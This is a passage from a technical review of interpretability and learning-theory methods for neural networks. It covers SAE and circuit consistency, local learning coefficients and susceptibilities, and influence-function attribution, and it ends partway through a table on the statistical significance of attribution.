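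At the small end, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used an SAE with only 15 features to sort the steps in a reasoning model's written-out thoughts. They trained it with five seeds and compared every pair. On average 93.3% of the features matched, or 140 of the 150 possible matches. This fits the trend with size, but the result isn't directly comparable with the 30% figure, because Venhoff and colleagues used a different model and averaged the activations over whole sentences, which removes much of the detail that a larger SAE is meant to capture.

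Smaller SAEs probably trade detail for consistency. An SAE with 15 features can describe only the broadest patterns in the activations, so separately trained SAEs have less room to differ. That may be enough for sorting reasoning steps, but someone looking for one specific dangerous concept would want the detail. Neither percentage measures the effect of retraining the language model, which stayed the same in both experiments.

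### Circuits and the choices behind them

To find a circuit, researchers typically compare two prompts. The original might be "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to", where the next word should be "Anna". The altered version has different names. While the network processes the original, the researcher replaces the value passing along one connection between components with its value from the altered prompt. The score of that connection, or edge, is the resulting change in the output:

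S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

Here x and x′ are the two prompts, M is the value passing along edge e, and Y measures how strongly the network's output favors the right answer. To find the circuit, researchers average the effects over many pairs of prompts and keep the edges with the largest ones. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, so most researchers use a faster approximation instead of the exact calculation. It is called edge attribution patching (EAP), and it multiplies the change in M by the gradient of Y.

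Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that a circuit found this way is an estimate from a sample, and that researchers usually report it without any measure of its uncertainty. When GPT-2 small completed sentences like the one above, the exact score of a typical edge varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

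Averaging removes much of this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a relative error of about 10%. That is small enough to identify an edge whose effect is far larger than the others. Mistakes are more likely near the cut-off, where a small error can move an edge into or out of the circuit.

Méloux and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. They repeated the circuit search on resampled data for three tasks and three language models. The average index was 0.561 when they drew prompts at random from the original dataset with replacement (a bootstrap). For two circuits of 100 edges each, that would mean 72 shared edges. The average was 0.790 with freshly generated prompts (88 shared edges) and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts.

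They take this as a sign that the mechanism is fairly robust to changes in wording but sensitive to sampling noise. The pattern is odd, because a bootstrap is meant to imitate the variation between fresh samples, so the first two figures should be similar. The average for paraphrases also leaves out one of the three tasks. The exact figures are therefore less convincing than the general finding that circuits change when the data change.

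Changing the method had larger effects. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings and compared each resulting circuit with the most typical one. On the name task, the index fell as low as 0.07. But these circuits had between 3 and 12 edges, and each gave a different answer from the full network on at least 69% of the prompts. The results show that standard tools can return a circuit that explains very little, and that reporting only the circuit would hide this. They do not show that several good explanations exist, because the circuits that disagree also fail to reproduce the model's behaviour.

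### Would two auditors agree?

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the systems' general logic. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asks whether circuits could supply this documentation, given that two competent auditors might choose different settings. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings on GPT-2 small and the name task, taking every option from a published implementation. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers matter most and how many components are involved.

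Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the circuits, was that the behaviour came from many components, mainly in early layers. The next most common, from 28.5%, was that it came from a few components, mainly in late layers, so an auditor who relied on this statement would contradict one who relied on the first.

Much of this disagreement comes from the size of the circuits, which ranged from 10 edges to 10,000. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge circuit has a Jaccard index of 0.001 with it, even though the two are compatible. Pairs with this size difference make up about 18% of the total. The median overlap of 4% therefore makes the circuits seem less compatible than they are.

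Mahale acknowledges the problem and repeats the analysis with size held fixed. When the statement covers only the layers, 27.1% of pairs of equal-sized circuits still disagree. With the fuller statement the figure is 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for random circuits of the same sizes. Circuit discovery seems to detect something real about the network, but two auditors would name different layers about a quarter of the time. This result comes from one small model and one task, and Mahale leaves open whether larger models would do better or worse.

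The measure used to judge the circuits affected the statements most. Holding it constant lowered the disagreement from 73.2% to 59.4%. The sample of prompts made almost no difference, unlike in Méloux and colleagues' bootstrap. A statement about early or late layers is much coarser than a list of edges, so it can easily stay the same when the list changes.

It is possible to remove the dependence on the exact prompts almost entirely. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, delete each example in the dataset with probability p, find a circuit from what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep a component only if they can be confident that it appears in more than a fraction τ of such circuits. They prove that, with 99.9% confidence, the decisions to keep or exclude a component stay the same for any dataset that differs from the original by at most r additions, deletions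 or substitutions, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With their usual settings for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to a single example. To cover five changes with the same τ, they would have to delete about 89% of the examples each time, which works only if the dataset is large. Anani and colleagues reached a radius of 59 in the most favourable case.

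The practical benefits may matter more than the guarantee. On ImageNet photographs, the certified circuits for ResNet-101, an image classifier, were 52% smaller than the ordinary ones and classified 95% of images correctly, compared with 83% for the ordinary ones. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the certified circuits had 58% fewer edges and the same accuracy. Many of the components whose inclusion depends on the data were apparently unnecessary or even harmful.

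The certificate applies only to one network, one discovery method and one set of settings, and it doesn't extend to a retrained model. Even for the same network, two auditors using different methods could certify different circuits.

### The same algorithm in different components

A defender of universality can reply that most of these comparisons are made at the wrong level. On this view, networks need to carry out the same steps, but the same head need not do the same job in each one. Mahale cites recent work by Bayat Makou and colleagues in support of this view. They changed the statistics of the prompts while keeping the task fixed, and found that circuits with different structures implemented the same computation.

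Mahale tested this explanation by checking whether different circuits were right on the same examples. They agreed barely more often than their accuracy alone would produce, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015. This is unsurprising for the smallest circuits, which were right only about half of the time and can hardly contain the whole mechanism. But kappa was also below 0.05 for larger circuits that were right about 95% of the time. If those circuits all captured one mechanism, they should fail on some of the same examples. This is a serious objection but not a decisive one, because their rare errors might instead depend on which minor components each circuit leaves out.

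Small networks that learn arithmetic allow a cleaner test, because researchers can work out the whole algorithm. The usual task is modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock face. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues described two ways in which networks do it. Both place the two numbers on a circle, at angles α and β. A "clock" network multiplies their coordinates to get the angle of the sum, using identities such as

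cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

A "pizza" network instead averages the two points. The midpoint lies on the line through the centre at angle (α + β)/2, and later layers can compute the sum from the direction of that line. The midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos((α − β)/2)|, which is close to zero when the two points are nearly opposite each other. The network compensates by using several circles, on which the numbers are spaced differently.

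The algorithm a network learned depended largely on its architecture, especially on how much freedom its attention had. But runs with the same architecture can also differ. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) studied a wider family of tasks that includes modular addition. Its networks all used the same general algorithm, but networks trained from different seeds used different counterparts of the circles. The paper calls this weak universality, as opposed to strong universality, in which every network learns the same features and circuits.

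McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that the clock and pizza networks both implement one more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. This is largely compatible with treating the two networks as different, because whether they share an algorithm depends on how abstractly it is described. At the most abstract level, any two networks that add correctly share the algorithm of addition. A claim of universality is therefore informative only if it identifies which details recur and leads to a prediction based on them. The distinction between clock and pizza is informative in this way, because it predicts that a pizza network will be less confident when the two numbers are nearly opposite on its circles.

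For language models, the best evidence that algorithms recur comes from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). Tigges and colleagues followed the circuits for several simple tasks, including the name task, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. During training, heads took on roles and later lost them to other heads, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Models of different sizes also used similar algorithms. This fits Bali and colleagues' finding that the residual stream is steadier than the heads that write to it. Algorithms also recurred in Lavie and colleagues' small attention layers, which learned to attend to the previous token in every run with standard attention.

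However, these tasks are simple and have few sensible solutions, and all the Pythia sizes were trained on the same text in the same order. The behaviours that most concern safety researchers, such as deception, could have many more mechanisms. Bali and colleagues retrained their models but compared heads one at a time, while Méloux and colleagues and Mahale compared whole circuits but never retrained the model. A direct test would be to look for the circuit behind one behaviour in many retrained networks, analysing each network several times. Without the repeated analyses, one couldn't tell whether two circuits differ because the networks do or because the method is noisy. When two analyses of the same network overlap by 0.56, a similar overlap between two different networks is no evidence that they work differently.

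## Interpreting a neighbourhood of weights instead of a point

Nearly all the methods in the previous section study a single trained weight vector, and sampling the posterior over all weight vectors is infeasible for a language model. As a compromise, some researchers, many at the research organisation Timaeus, sample weight vectors close to the trained one and measure how the loss changes. A weight that takes part in a computation can't move far without making some predictions worse, so it may be possible to learn how a network works from which weights can move and which predictions get worse.

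### The local posterior

These methods replace the usual prior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weight vector w*. The resulting local posterior is

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ Lₙ(w) − (γ/2) |w − w*|²)

where |w − w*|² is the sum of the squared changes in the weights. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, chose it because they wanted to study one particular trained network.

The constant nβ sets how strongly a higher loss lowers a weight vector's probability, so it acts as an effective number of examples. The constant γ sets the strength of a spring-like pull towards w*. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, the samples have a variance of about 1/(nβh + γ). In a flat direction, only this pull limits the samples, so their variance is 1/γ. The loss limits the samples more than the pull does only where h is greater than γ/(nβ).

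In the a b x model with w* = (1, 1), nβ = 1,000 and γ = 10, the loss has a curvature of 2 across the hyperbola ab = 1, which gives the samples a standard deviation of about 0.02 in that direction. Their standard deviation along the hyperbola is about 0.3, so they fill a thin strip that follows the curve for a short distance. They practically never reach (−1, −1), where the loss is also zero, because the spring lowers the density there by a factor of e⁴⁰.

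These samples don't show that the second solution exists or how often training would reach it. The same is true in a large network, where the local posterior describes the surroundings of only one solution. If another seed would have led to a different mechanism, the samples won't contain it.

### Estimating the local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the exponent λ in the volume law V(ε) ∝ ε^λ. Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a large network, but Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, showed how to estimate λ from an average loss. One starts the noisy sampler SGLD at w*, lets it wander under the local posterior, and records the loss as it goes. The estimate is the average rise in loss, multiplied by nβ:

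λ̂ = nβ (average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*))

To see why this works, suppose the spring is weak. By the volume law, the volume of weight vectors whose loss has risen by almost exactly ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The local posterior weights this volume by exp(−nβε). The average of ε over the resulting distribution is λ/(nβ), so multiplying by nβ gives λ. For example, in a single direction with curvature h, the samples have variance 1/(nβh), and the average rise in loss is h/2 times that, or 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, the correct value, whatever the curvature.

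A strong spring spoils this result. Ji and colleagues show that when the loss is quadratic, each direction contributes

½ × nβh / (nβh + γ)

which is close to 1/2 only when nβh is much larger than γ. In the a b x model, the true λ is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), where the curvatures are 2 and about 100. With nβ = 100,000 and γ = 300, the formula gives 0.50 at both points. With nβ = 3 and the same γ, it gives 0.01 at the first and 0.25 at the second. The two networks compute the same function and have the same LLC, so the difference between these estimates comes entirely from the arbitrary scale of the weights.

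In theory, nβ should be large. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a theorem by Watanabe that the estimate is correct on average for large n if β is proportional to 1/log n. With a million examples and β = 1/log n, nβ would be about 72,000.

The theorem also assumes that w* is a local minimum of the population loss, which a language model's final weights usually are not. If the loss can still fall nearby, the sampler moves towards lower loss and the estimate can be negative, although the true LLC never is. For example, with a loss of (u − 0.2)²/2, a sampler centred on u = 0 with nβ = 100 and a very weak spring gives an estimate of −1.5.

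Comparing LLC estimates from different points in training may be more reliable than trusting any single estimate. In a 2025 paper, Hoogland and colleagues tracked the estimated LLC of small transformers through training and found that its changes marked stages of learning. George Wang and colleagues then varied the weights of one attention head at a time, holding the others fixed. This "refined" LLC separated heads with different roles in a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights.

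In that model, two second-layer heads are induction heads, which continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text, and three first-layer heads supply them with information. When George Wang and colleagues switched off the other six second-layer heads, the model mainly got worse at predicting common short sequences. Switching heads off is a separate test, so it gives some assurance that the differences in the refined LLC reflect real differences between the heads. But a simpler measure, such as curvature, might show a stage of learning just as clearly as the LLC does.

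### Responses to a change in the data

The LLC gives one number per network or per head. To find out what a head is for, Baker and colleagues measure how its LLC would change if the training data changed slightly.

Suppose a small fraction δ of the data comes from a new source, such as legal text. This slightly changes the posterior average of a quantity A(w) that depends on the weights. The susceptibility χ is the rate of this change as δ increases from zero, divided by nβ.

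Measuring this directly would mean sampling a second posterior for the changed data. Baker and colleagues avoid that with a standard result from statistical physics. Let ΔL(w) be the loss of w on the new source minus its loss on the original data. The mixture's loss is then L(w) + δ ΔL(w), so the change in the data multiplies the probability of each w by a factor proportional to exp(−nβ δ ΔL(w)). For small δ, this makes weight vectors that do better than average on the new source slightly more probable, and the others slightly less. The average of A therefore changes by −nβδ times the covariance of A and ΔL, and dividing by nβδ gives

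χ = −Cov(A, ΔL)

Because the covariance is over the original posterior, one set of samples is enough to predict the response to any small change in the data.

The one-weight model c x illustrates this. Suppose the correct slope is 1 in the original data and 2 in the new source. The best slope for the mixture is then 1 + δ. If A is the slope c itself, its average rises with δ at a rate of 1, so the susceptibility should be 1/(nβ). Under the original posterior, c has variance 1/(nβ). The difference in loss is ΔL = (c − 2)²/2 − (c − 1)²/2 = 3/2 − c, so its covariance with c is −1/(nβ), and the formula gives the correct susceptibility. We can therefore use the fluctuations of c around 1 to calculate how c would respond to the new data.

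For an attention head, Baker and colleagues define A as the rise in loss when only that head's weights vary. Its average equals the head's refined LLC estimate, apart from the factor nβ. They also restrict the new data source to a single token in a single context, so the susceptibility describes how the constraints on the head would change if that token appeared in that context more often.

After they subtract each head's average, a negative value means that disturbing the head in ways that raise the overall loss also tends to make this token less probable, so the head probably helps to predict it. A positive value means that the same disturbances make the token more probable, so the head was lowering its probability.

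### Finding the induction heads

Baker and colleagues applied this to the same two-layer language model, which has eight heads per layer. They took 20,000 tokens from each of several text sources, calculated a susceptibility for every token and head, and put the values in a table called the response matrix, with a row for each token and a column for each head. They then used principal component analysis on each layer separately, which finds the combination of columns that accounts for the most variance, then the next, and so on.

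The first component explained 95.34% of the variance in the first layer and 99.14% in the second, and was nearly the same for every head. If all pairs of heads were equally correlated, their correlations would be about 0.95 in the first layer and 0.99 in the second. One can therefore predict how a head responds to a token almost entirely from the response of another head in its layer. Baker and colleagues link this shared pattern to learning where words begin and end, because its sign differs between tokens that start words and tokens that finish them. The pattern could also arise because some predictions are easier to disturb, whichever head one changes. It doesn't just reflect how hard each token is to predict, because the susceptibilities had very little correlation with the model's loss on each token.

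The differences between heads, which matter most for finding circuits, are in the small remaining variance. The second component explained only 1.83% of the variance in the first layer and 0.39% in the second. It had one sign on all five heads of the induction circuit and the opposite sign on all the others. In the data, it contrasted repeated sequences with word endings. The third component was smaller and seemed to involve closing brackets, though it matched the known bracket heads less closely.

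The component has only 0.39% of the variance, but it is probably not noise. Any component after a uniform first one must split the heads by sign, but there are 127 ways to split eight heads into two groups, so getting the right split in both layers by chance is unlikely. Baker and colleagues also found the same connection with the induction circuit in all four models they trained from different seeds. This is good evidence that the method can find a known circuit, but weaker evidence about unknown circuits, because someone who didn't already know which heads belonged together would have less reason to trust such a small component.

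Baker and colleagues consider sampling quality the method's main limitation. They acknowledge that the effect of SGLD's settings on the results is poorly understood. Each component also needs its own set of samples, so the computation grows with the number of heads.

### Clusters of tokens

A token's susceptibilities to all the heads form a list of numbers, and tokens that a model predicts in similar ways should have similar lists. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested this on Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. They computed the lists for 780,000 tokens in context, removed the response that all heads share, and connected each token to its 45 nearest neighbours. They then searched for groups of tokens with many connections to each other and few to other tokens.

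Gordon and colleagues found 510 such clusters. Many group tokens by their role in the text rather than their spelling. An opening bracket after the name of a mathematical function is in a different cluster from one that introduces an option in a multiple-choice question. The letters h, u, y, o and w are in the same cluster when they are variables after a multiplication sign. A language model labelled the clusters, and the researchers checked the labels by hand.

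For an independent comparison, they used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that another group had trained on the larger Pythia-70M. They counted a cluster as matched if some SAE feature was unusually active on at least 80% of the cluster's sampled tokens. By this measure, 259 of the 510 clusters had a match, and most of the matching features were active on less than 5% of tokens from other clusters. So two very different methods, one using activations and the other using changes to weights, find some of the same patterns. However, both could be detecting patterns that are obvious in the text, such as closing quotation marks, without showing how the model handles them.

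Gordon and colleagues also tested whether the loss surface matters. They repeated the analysis with nβ set to zero, which removes the loss from the local posterior and leaves only Gaussian noise around the trained weights. The number of clusters fell to 288, and the clusters were smaller and contained less varied tokens. Opening and closing quotation marks no longer separated. The first component's share of the variance rose from 71% to 87%, so the heads were harder to tell apart.

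This control shows that the loss term contributes something, but random noise alone still produces more than half as many clusters. Part of the remaining difference may come from the size of the changes to the weights. With the same γ, plain noise moves the weights further in steep directions and probably damages the predictions more. A stricter control would shrink the noise until it raised the loss as much as the posterior samples do.

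The same procedure found fewer clusters in larger models, between 241 and 358 in five Pythia models with 31 million to 1.4 billion weights. The clusters from Pythia-14M remained coherent in these models, so the patterns had not disappeared. Gordon and colleagues suggest that this happened because sampling is harder with more weights and distances between longer lists of susceptibilities are noisier.

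### Patterning: running the method backwards

If susceptibilities predict how a network's internals respond to a change in the data, one can ask which change in the data would produce a desired response. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, write the prediction as

dμ = χ dh

where dh lists small changes in the weight given to each training example, χ is the response matrix (with examples now as columns), and dμ lists the resulting changes in the measured quantities. There are usually far more examples than quantities, so many choices of dh give the same dμ. Wang and Murfet choose the smallest, dh = χ⁺ dμ, where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the matrix.

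In their first experiment, they tried to control the induction circuit. They identified the tokens that load most strongly on the induction side of the second component, and multiplied the loss on those tokens during training by 0, 1, 2 or 4. They trained four models at each setting. At 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. At 2 and 4, the heads formed earlier than usual, and models trained at 4 often had three instead of one or two.

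The experiment is more interesting as a check on susceptibilities than for its result, because the calculation selected the tokens without a definition of repetition. Anyone who knew about induction heads could have chosen such tokens by hand, and a model is expected to learn less about repetition when repeated sequences no longer count towards its loss.

The second, harder experiment involves different solutions with equal loss. The task is to decide whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. Wang and Murfet used a training set from earlier work that leaves out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network can then classify every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets. Testing it on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned. Networks trained on the original data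 averaged 0.31 accuracy on those strings, and most had learned to count.

The free-energy formula given earlier implies that a posterior favours the solution with the lower LLC when the losses are equal. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training examples that would raise the LLC of one solution more than the other's. They measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks that covered both rules, found the kinds of string with the largest differences, and generated more of them. Both rules give the same answer on all the added strings, so the new examples do not directly indicate which rule to use.

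They then trained 100 networks on each modified dataset. Adding "almost nested" strings, correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, was meant to favour counting. All 100 networks learned to count, with an average accuracy of 0.004 on the strings left out. Adding "almost equal" strings was meant to favour nesting, and average accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.497.

The second intervention was meant to raise the LLC of the counting solutions. Instead, the measured LLC fell for both kinds of solution, but it fell further for nesting, so the difference between them still moved in the intended direction. Wang and Murfet suggest that their change to the data was too large for a theory of small changes. The intervention's success is therefore a less convincing test of the detailed theory, though its effect on training is clear.

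They also acknowledge that the argument assumes SGD finds the solutions with high posterior probability, the disputed assumption discussed earlier. Their own baseline results cast doubt on it. With 100,000 examples, a difference of 1 in the LLC gives posterior odds of 100,000 to 1, so unless the two solutions have nearly equal LLCs, sampling from the posterior would almost never produce the mixture of rules that ordinary training produced. The LLC may still indicate which way a change in the data will push SGD, even if it doesn't give the probabilities.

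Patterning could compare the two rules only because the researchers already had networks that had learned each one. Sampling around a network that counts brackets would not have revealed that a network could learn the nesting rule instead. Learning about other solutions still requires training more networks.

### A test in a billion-weight model

The experiments so far used small models, and except for the induction heads and the brackets, nobody knew the right answer in advance. Ji and colleagues tested the approach in Pythia-1B, which has 144 components (eight attention heads and one MLP in each of 16 layers). They used all 154 checkpoints that the model's developers saved during training. The task was to predict the next closing bracket in a string with several types of bracket.

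They first found the circuit for this task without using the loss surface. They switched components off and replaced parts of their output, which let them assign 26 components to five stages, from reading the brackets to choosing the right closing one. When they removed the part of the signal that records which brackets are open, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random parts of the same size left it at about 60%.

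They then measured curvature for every component at every checkpoint. Their loss was the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, which makes the trained weights an exact minimum and avoids negative LLCs. They computed the total curvature from the Fisher matrix described earlier and compared it with the component's causal effect, meaning the change in the model's predictions when they set the component's output to zero.

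Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in a component's curvature and changes in its causal effect had a median partial rank correlation of 0.51, controlling for training step, loss and weight size. The correlation was positive for 97% of components, so components tend to become more tightly constrained when their causal effect grows.

However, most of this agreement is not specific to the component. When Ji and colleagues replaced each component's causal effect with the median over the whole model, the correlation was still 0.50. It was 0.26 when they used the causal effect of another component chosen at random. The agreement was only slightly stronger for the 26 components of the circuit (0.56) than for the other 118 (0.49). A researcher who watched the curvature of one head would mainly learn when the model as a whole was changing.

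At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues also compared the 144 components with each other. Ranking them by LLC estimate gave a similar order to ranking them by causal effect, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text. They had not identified the circuit for natural text, so it isn't clear whether the method failed there or whether the model uses other components.

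Measuring one component at a time can also miss duplication between components. The eight heads in the first layer partly duplicate each other, so switching them all off does much more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Changes in their summed curvature correlated with that sum (0.71) but not with the effect of switching them all off (0.03). A refined LLC or a susceptibility that varies one head at a time probably misses this duplication too.

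### How far the samples move

Ji and colleagues' most serious criticism concerns the sampling itself. In Pythia-1B, SGLD with standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions, so the samples did not usefully describe the solution's neighbourhood. With a spring strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected almost nothing but the spring.

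The variance formula shows how this can happen. For their largest model, Pythia-1.4B, Gordon and colleagues used γ = 300 and nβ = 10, which gives a standard deviation of 0.058 in a flat direction. If a typical weight is about 0.02, the samples move it by about three times its size. Limiting the movement to a tenth of the weight's size would take γ = 250,000. The loss would then outweigh the spring only in directions with a curvature above 25,000, and in all other directions the samples would be close to Gaussian noise.

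Gordon and colleagues' control with plain noise is a partial answer. It shows that the loss affects their samples in Pythia-14M, but not that those samples preserve the model's predictions. Clusters can be real and useful even if the samples come from damaged versions of the network, but they are then evidence about how the network breaks under fairly large disturbances rather than about its local geometry.

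Distant samples may contain information that nearby ones miss. During training, Pythia-1B gradually learned to represent the distance back to the last unmatched opening bracket. Estimates from wide-ranging SGLD tracked this development with a correlation of 0.46, while none of Ji and colleagues' strictly local measurements tracked it. But they think the wide-ranging sampler mostly detected a trend shared across the model.

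### What sampling adds to curvature

The main reason to estimate a network's LLC by sampling is that it can't, in principle, be worked out from the curvature. The curvature is zero both in a direction where the loss rises as u⁴ and in one that is completely flat, but only the first adds to the LLC.

In practice the difference may be small. Ji and colleagues calculated the LLC estimate for Pythia-1B twice on the same samples, once with the real loss and once with its quadratic approximation. While the samples stayed in the region where the model's predictions were preserved, the two estimates typically differed by about 0.03%, so the LLC estimate there almost entirely reflected ordinary curvature.

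They also found that the estimate isn't a stable summary. If the volume law holds, the estimate should level off at λ as nβ increases. Using the curvature in all directions, they calculated that a 100-fold increase in nβ would instead raise it about 15-fold, because the model has directions of every degree of steepness and more of them contribute as nβ grows. This model may not have a single effective dimension at these scales.

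Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark is the best defence of sampling. They used deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinear function between them. The a b x model is the smallest example. These networks have many flat and nearly flat directions, but mathematicians have worked out their exact LLCs, so researchers can check a sampler's estimates against the true values. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers on networks with up to about 100 million weights.

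All five could give estimates that were accurate on average with a suitable step size. Plain SGLD was the hardest to use, because the step sizes that gave accurate averages also made many of its runs diverge. A version that rescales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients, as the optimiser RMSProp does, was accurate over a much wider range of step sizes. It was also better at ranking networks by their LLC, which matters more than exact values when tracking a model through training. Gordon and colleagues used this kind of sampler.

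Sampling can therefore measure the LLC correctly in large networks where curvature alone would give the wrong answer, but nobody has proved that it always will. The standard convergence theorems assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with the weights, but the loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N. Even the two-layer model a b x has gradients that grow as the cube of the weights. Hitchcock and Hoogland treat the samplers' success as an unexplained empirical fact.

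The reply also doesn't settle what happens in language models. The benchmark's networks sit exactly at a minimum and can represent the target perfectly, and neither is true of Pythia. When Hitchcock and Hoogland moved to a four-layer language model, they had no true LLC to compare with, so they could only check whether the estimates were consistent. The rescaled sampler gave consistent estimates, while plain SGLD did not. If the step size was too large, the rescaled sampler failed obviously, but plain SGLD could return a wrong number that looked believable.

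Both results can be correct. Sampling can recover an exponent where a definite one exists, and Pythia-1B may not have one that samplers can measure without disturbing its predictions. Researchers could test this in other models by reporting how much their samples change the predictions and by calculating the estimate from curvature alone on the same samples. If the two estimates agree, the simpler curvature estimate is enough. If they differ only once the samples have begun to damage the model, the difference is weak evidence about the trained solution.

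## Tracing behaviour to training data when the outcome is random

Training data attribution, the search for the examples behind a model's output, usually compares two models. If w is the result of training on the full dataset, and w₋ₖ is the result of training without example k, the attribution of k to a test example z is

τ(k, z) = ℓ(z, w₋ₖ) − ℓ(z, w)

A positive value means the model predicts z worse without example k. But the formula doesn't specify which w₋ₖ to use. Retraining with another seed changes the loss on z even on the same dataset, so the difference may be mostly due to the seed rather than to removing example k.

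Suppose the two-input model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained on 100 examples that all have x₁ = x₂ = 1, with labels that average 1 and include one label of 3. Training makes w₁ + w₂ equal to the average label, and removing the example labelled 3 lowers that average by about 0.02. On the input (1, 0), where the output is w₁, retraining without that example from the same starting weights lowers the output by 0.01. But as we saw earlier, drawing new starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives this output a standard deviation of 0.07, so a single retraining with a new seed would mostly show the effect of the seed.

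### How many runs it takes

Suppose that removing an example raises the loss on z by 0.01 on average, and that changing only the seed makes this loss vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. With m independent runs on each dataset, the difference between the two average losses has a standard error of 0.05 × √(2/m). For 0.01 to equal three standard errors, m must be 450, so measuring the effect of one example takes 450 runs with it and 450 without. All comparisons can share the 450 runs on the full dataset, but testing every example in a dataset of 50,000 would still take another 450 runs per example, or 22.5 million runs.

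Groups of examples are much easier to test, because the number of runs needed falls with the square of the effect's size. If ten similar examples together shift the loss by 0.1, about five runs on each dataset are enough.

Using the same seeds on both datasets can also reduce the noise. This removes it completely in the two-input model, but may not help much in a real network, because training amplifies tiny differences, as Summers and Dinneen found.

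### The classical influence function

The influence function, a technique from classical statistics, estimates the effect of removing an example without retraining. Lower the weight of example k slightly, so that training minimises Lₙ(w) − ε ℓ(zₖ, w). At the old minimum w*, the gradient is now −ε∇ℓ(zₖ, w*). The Hessian H, the table of the loss's curvatures, gives the change in the gradient for each small movement of the weights. The movement that brings the gradient back to zero leads to

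w*(ε) ≈ w* + ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(zₖ, w*)

Setting ε = 1/n removes the example. Multiplying the movement by the gradient of the loss on z then gives an estimate of τ(k, z).

For example, let a single weight c estimate the average of the 100 labels above, with loss (c − y)²/2. The curvature is 1 and the gradient for the label of 3 is 1 − 3 = −2, so the formula predicts that c falls by 0.02. The exact figure is 0.0202.

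Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, explain that the derivation assumes a strongly convex loss, which has exactly one minimum. In a flat direction the curvature is zero, so H has no inverse. The two-input model has a line of minima both before and after the removal, and the formula cannot determine which one a new run would reach. Real training also often stops before reaching any minimum, and some directions may then have negative curvature.

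The usual remedy is damping, which adds a positive number λ to the curvature in every direction. Researchers also often replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is similar but never has negative curvature for common losses. The formula then always gives a result, but that result may not answer the original question.

### What influence functions measure instead

Bae and colleagues compared influence functions with actual retraining. The two agreed well for logistic regression, which has one minimum, but poorly for neural networks. They traced most of the disagreement to three causes:

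- Retraining starts from random weights, while the influence function describes a small movement from the trained ones.
- Damping penalises movement away from the trained weights.
- If training stopped early, retraining to a minimum also includes the effect of training for longer.

The errors from treating the response as linear and from solving the equations approximately were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately answer a different question, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) writes out its objective, which for removing one example becomes

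(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(w, w*) − ε ℓ(zₖ, w) + (λ/2) |w − w*|²

Here w* is the trained weight vector, whether or not training had finished. Dᵢ measures how far the new network's output on example i is from the trained network's. For cross-entropy, it is the KL divergence between their predictions. The minimum is a network that does somewhat worse on example k but otherwise keeps its predictions and weights close to the original. When ε is zero, w* minimises the objective exactly, so the response is well defined even with flat directions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the damped Gauss–Newton formula is the exact influence for this objective but only approximates the effect of retraining.

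This response can still help find mislabelled or influential examples, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the same interpretation for language models. But it can't show whether a new run would have found a different kind of solution. In the bracket task described earlier, for example, a small change in the weights of a network that counts brackets would not reveal that new runs on changed data might learn to check nesting.

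### Attribution as a random quantity

Nguyen and colleagues measured how often the effect of removing a training example can be distinguished from the noise of training. They kept their datasets small (150 images of three handwritten digits and 500 photographs from CIFAR-10) so that they could retrain without each image in turn. They trained with ten seeds and kept the last five checkpoints of each run, which gave 50 networks with each image and 50 without. They tested the effect of every training image on every test image, 135,000 pairs for the digits and 250,000 for the photographs.

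The table gives the average p-value. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the example had no effect. The last row uses the full digit dataset but only 1,000 pairs.

| Network | Training images | What varied | Average p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 150 digits | Starting weights | 0.331 |
| Small convolutional | 150 digits | Batches only | 0.025 |
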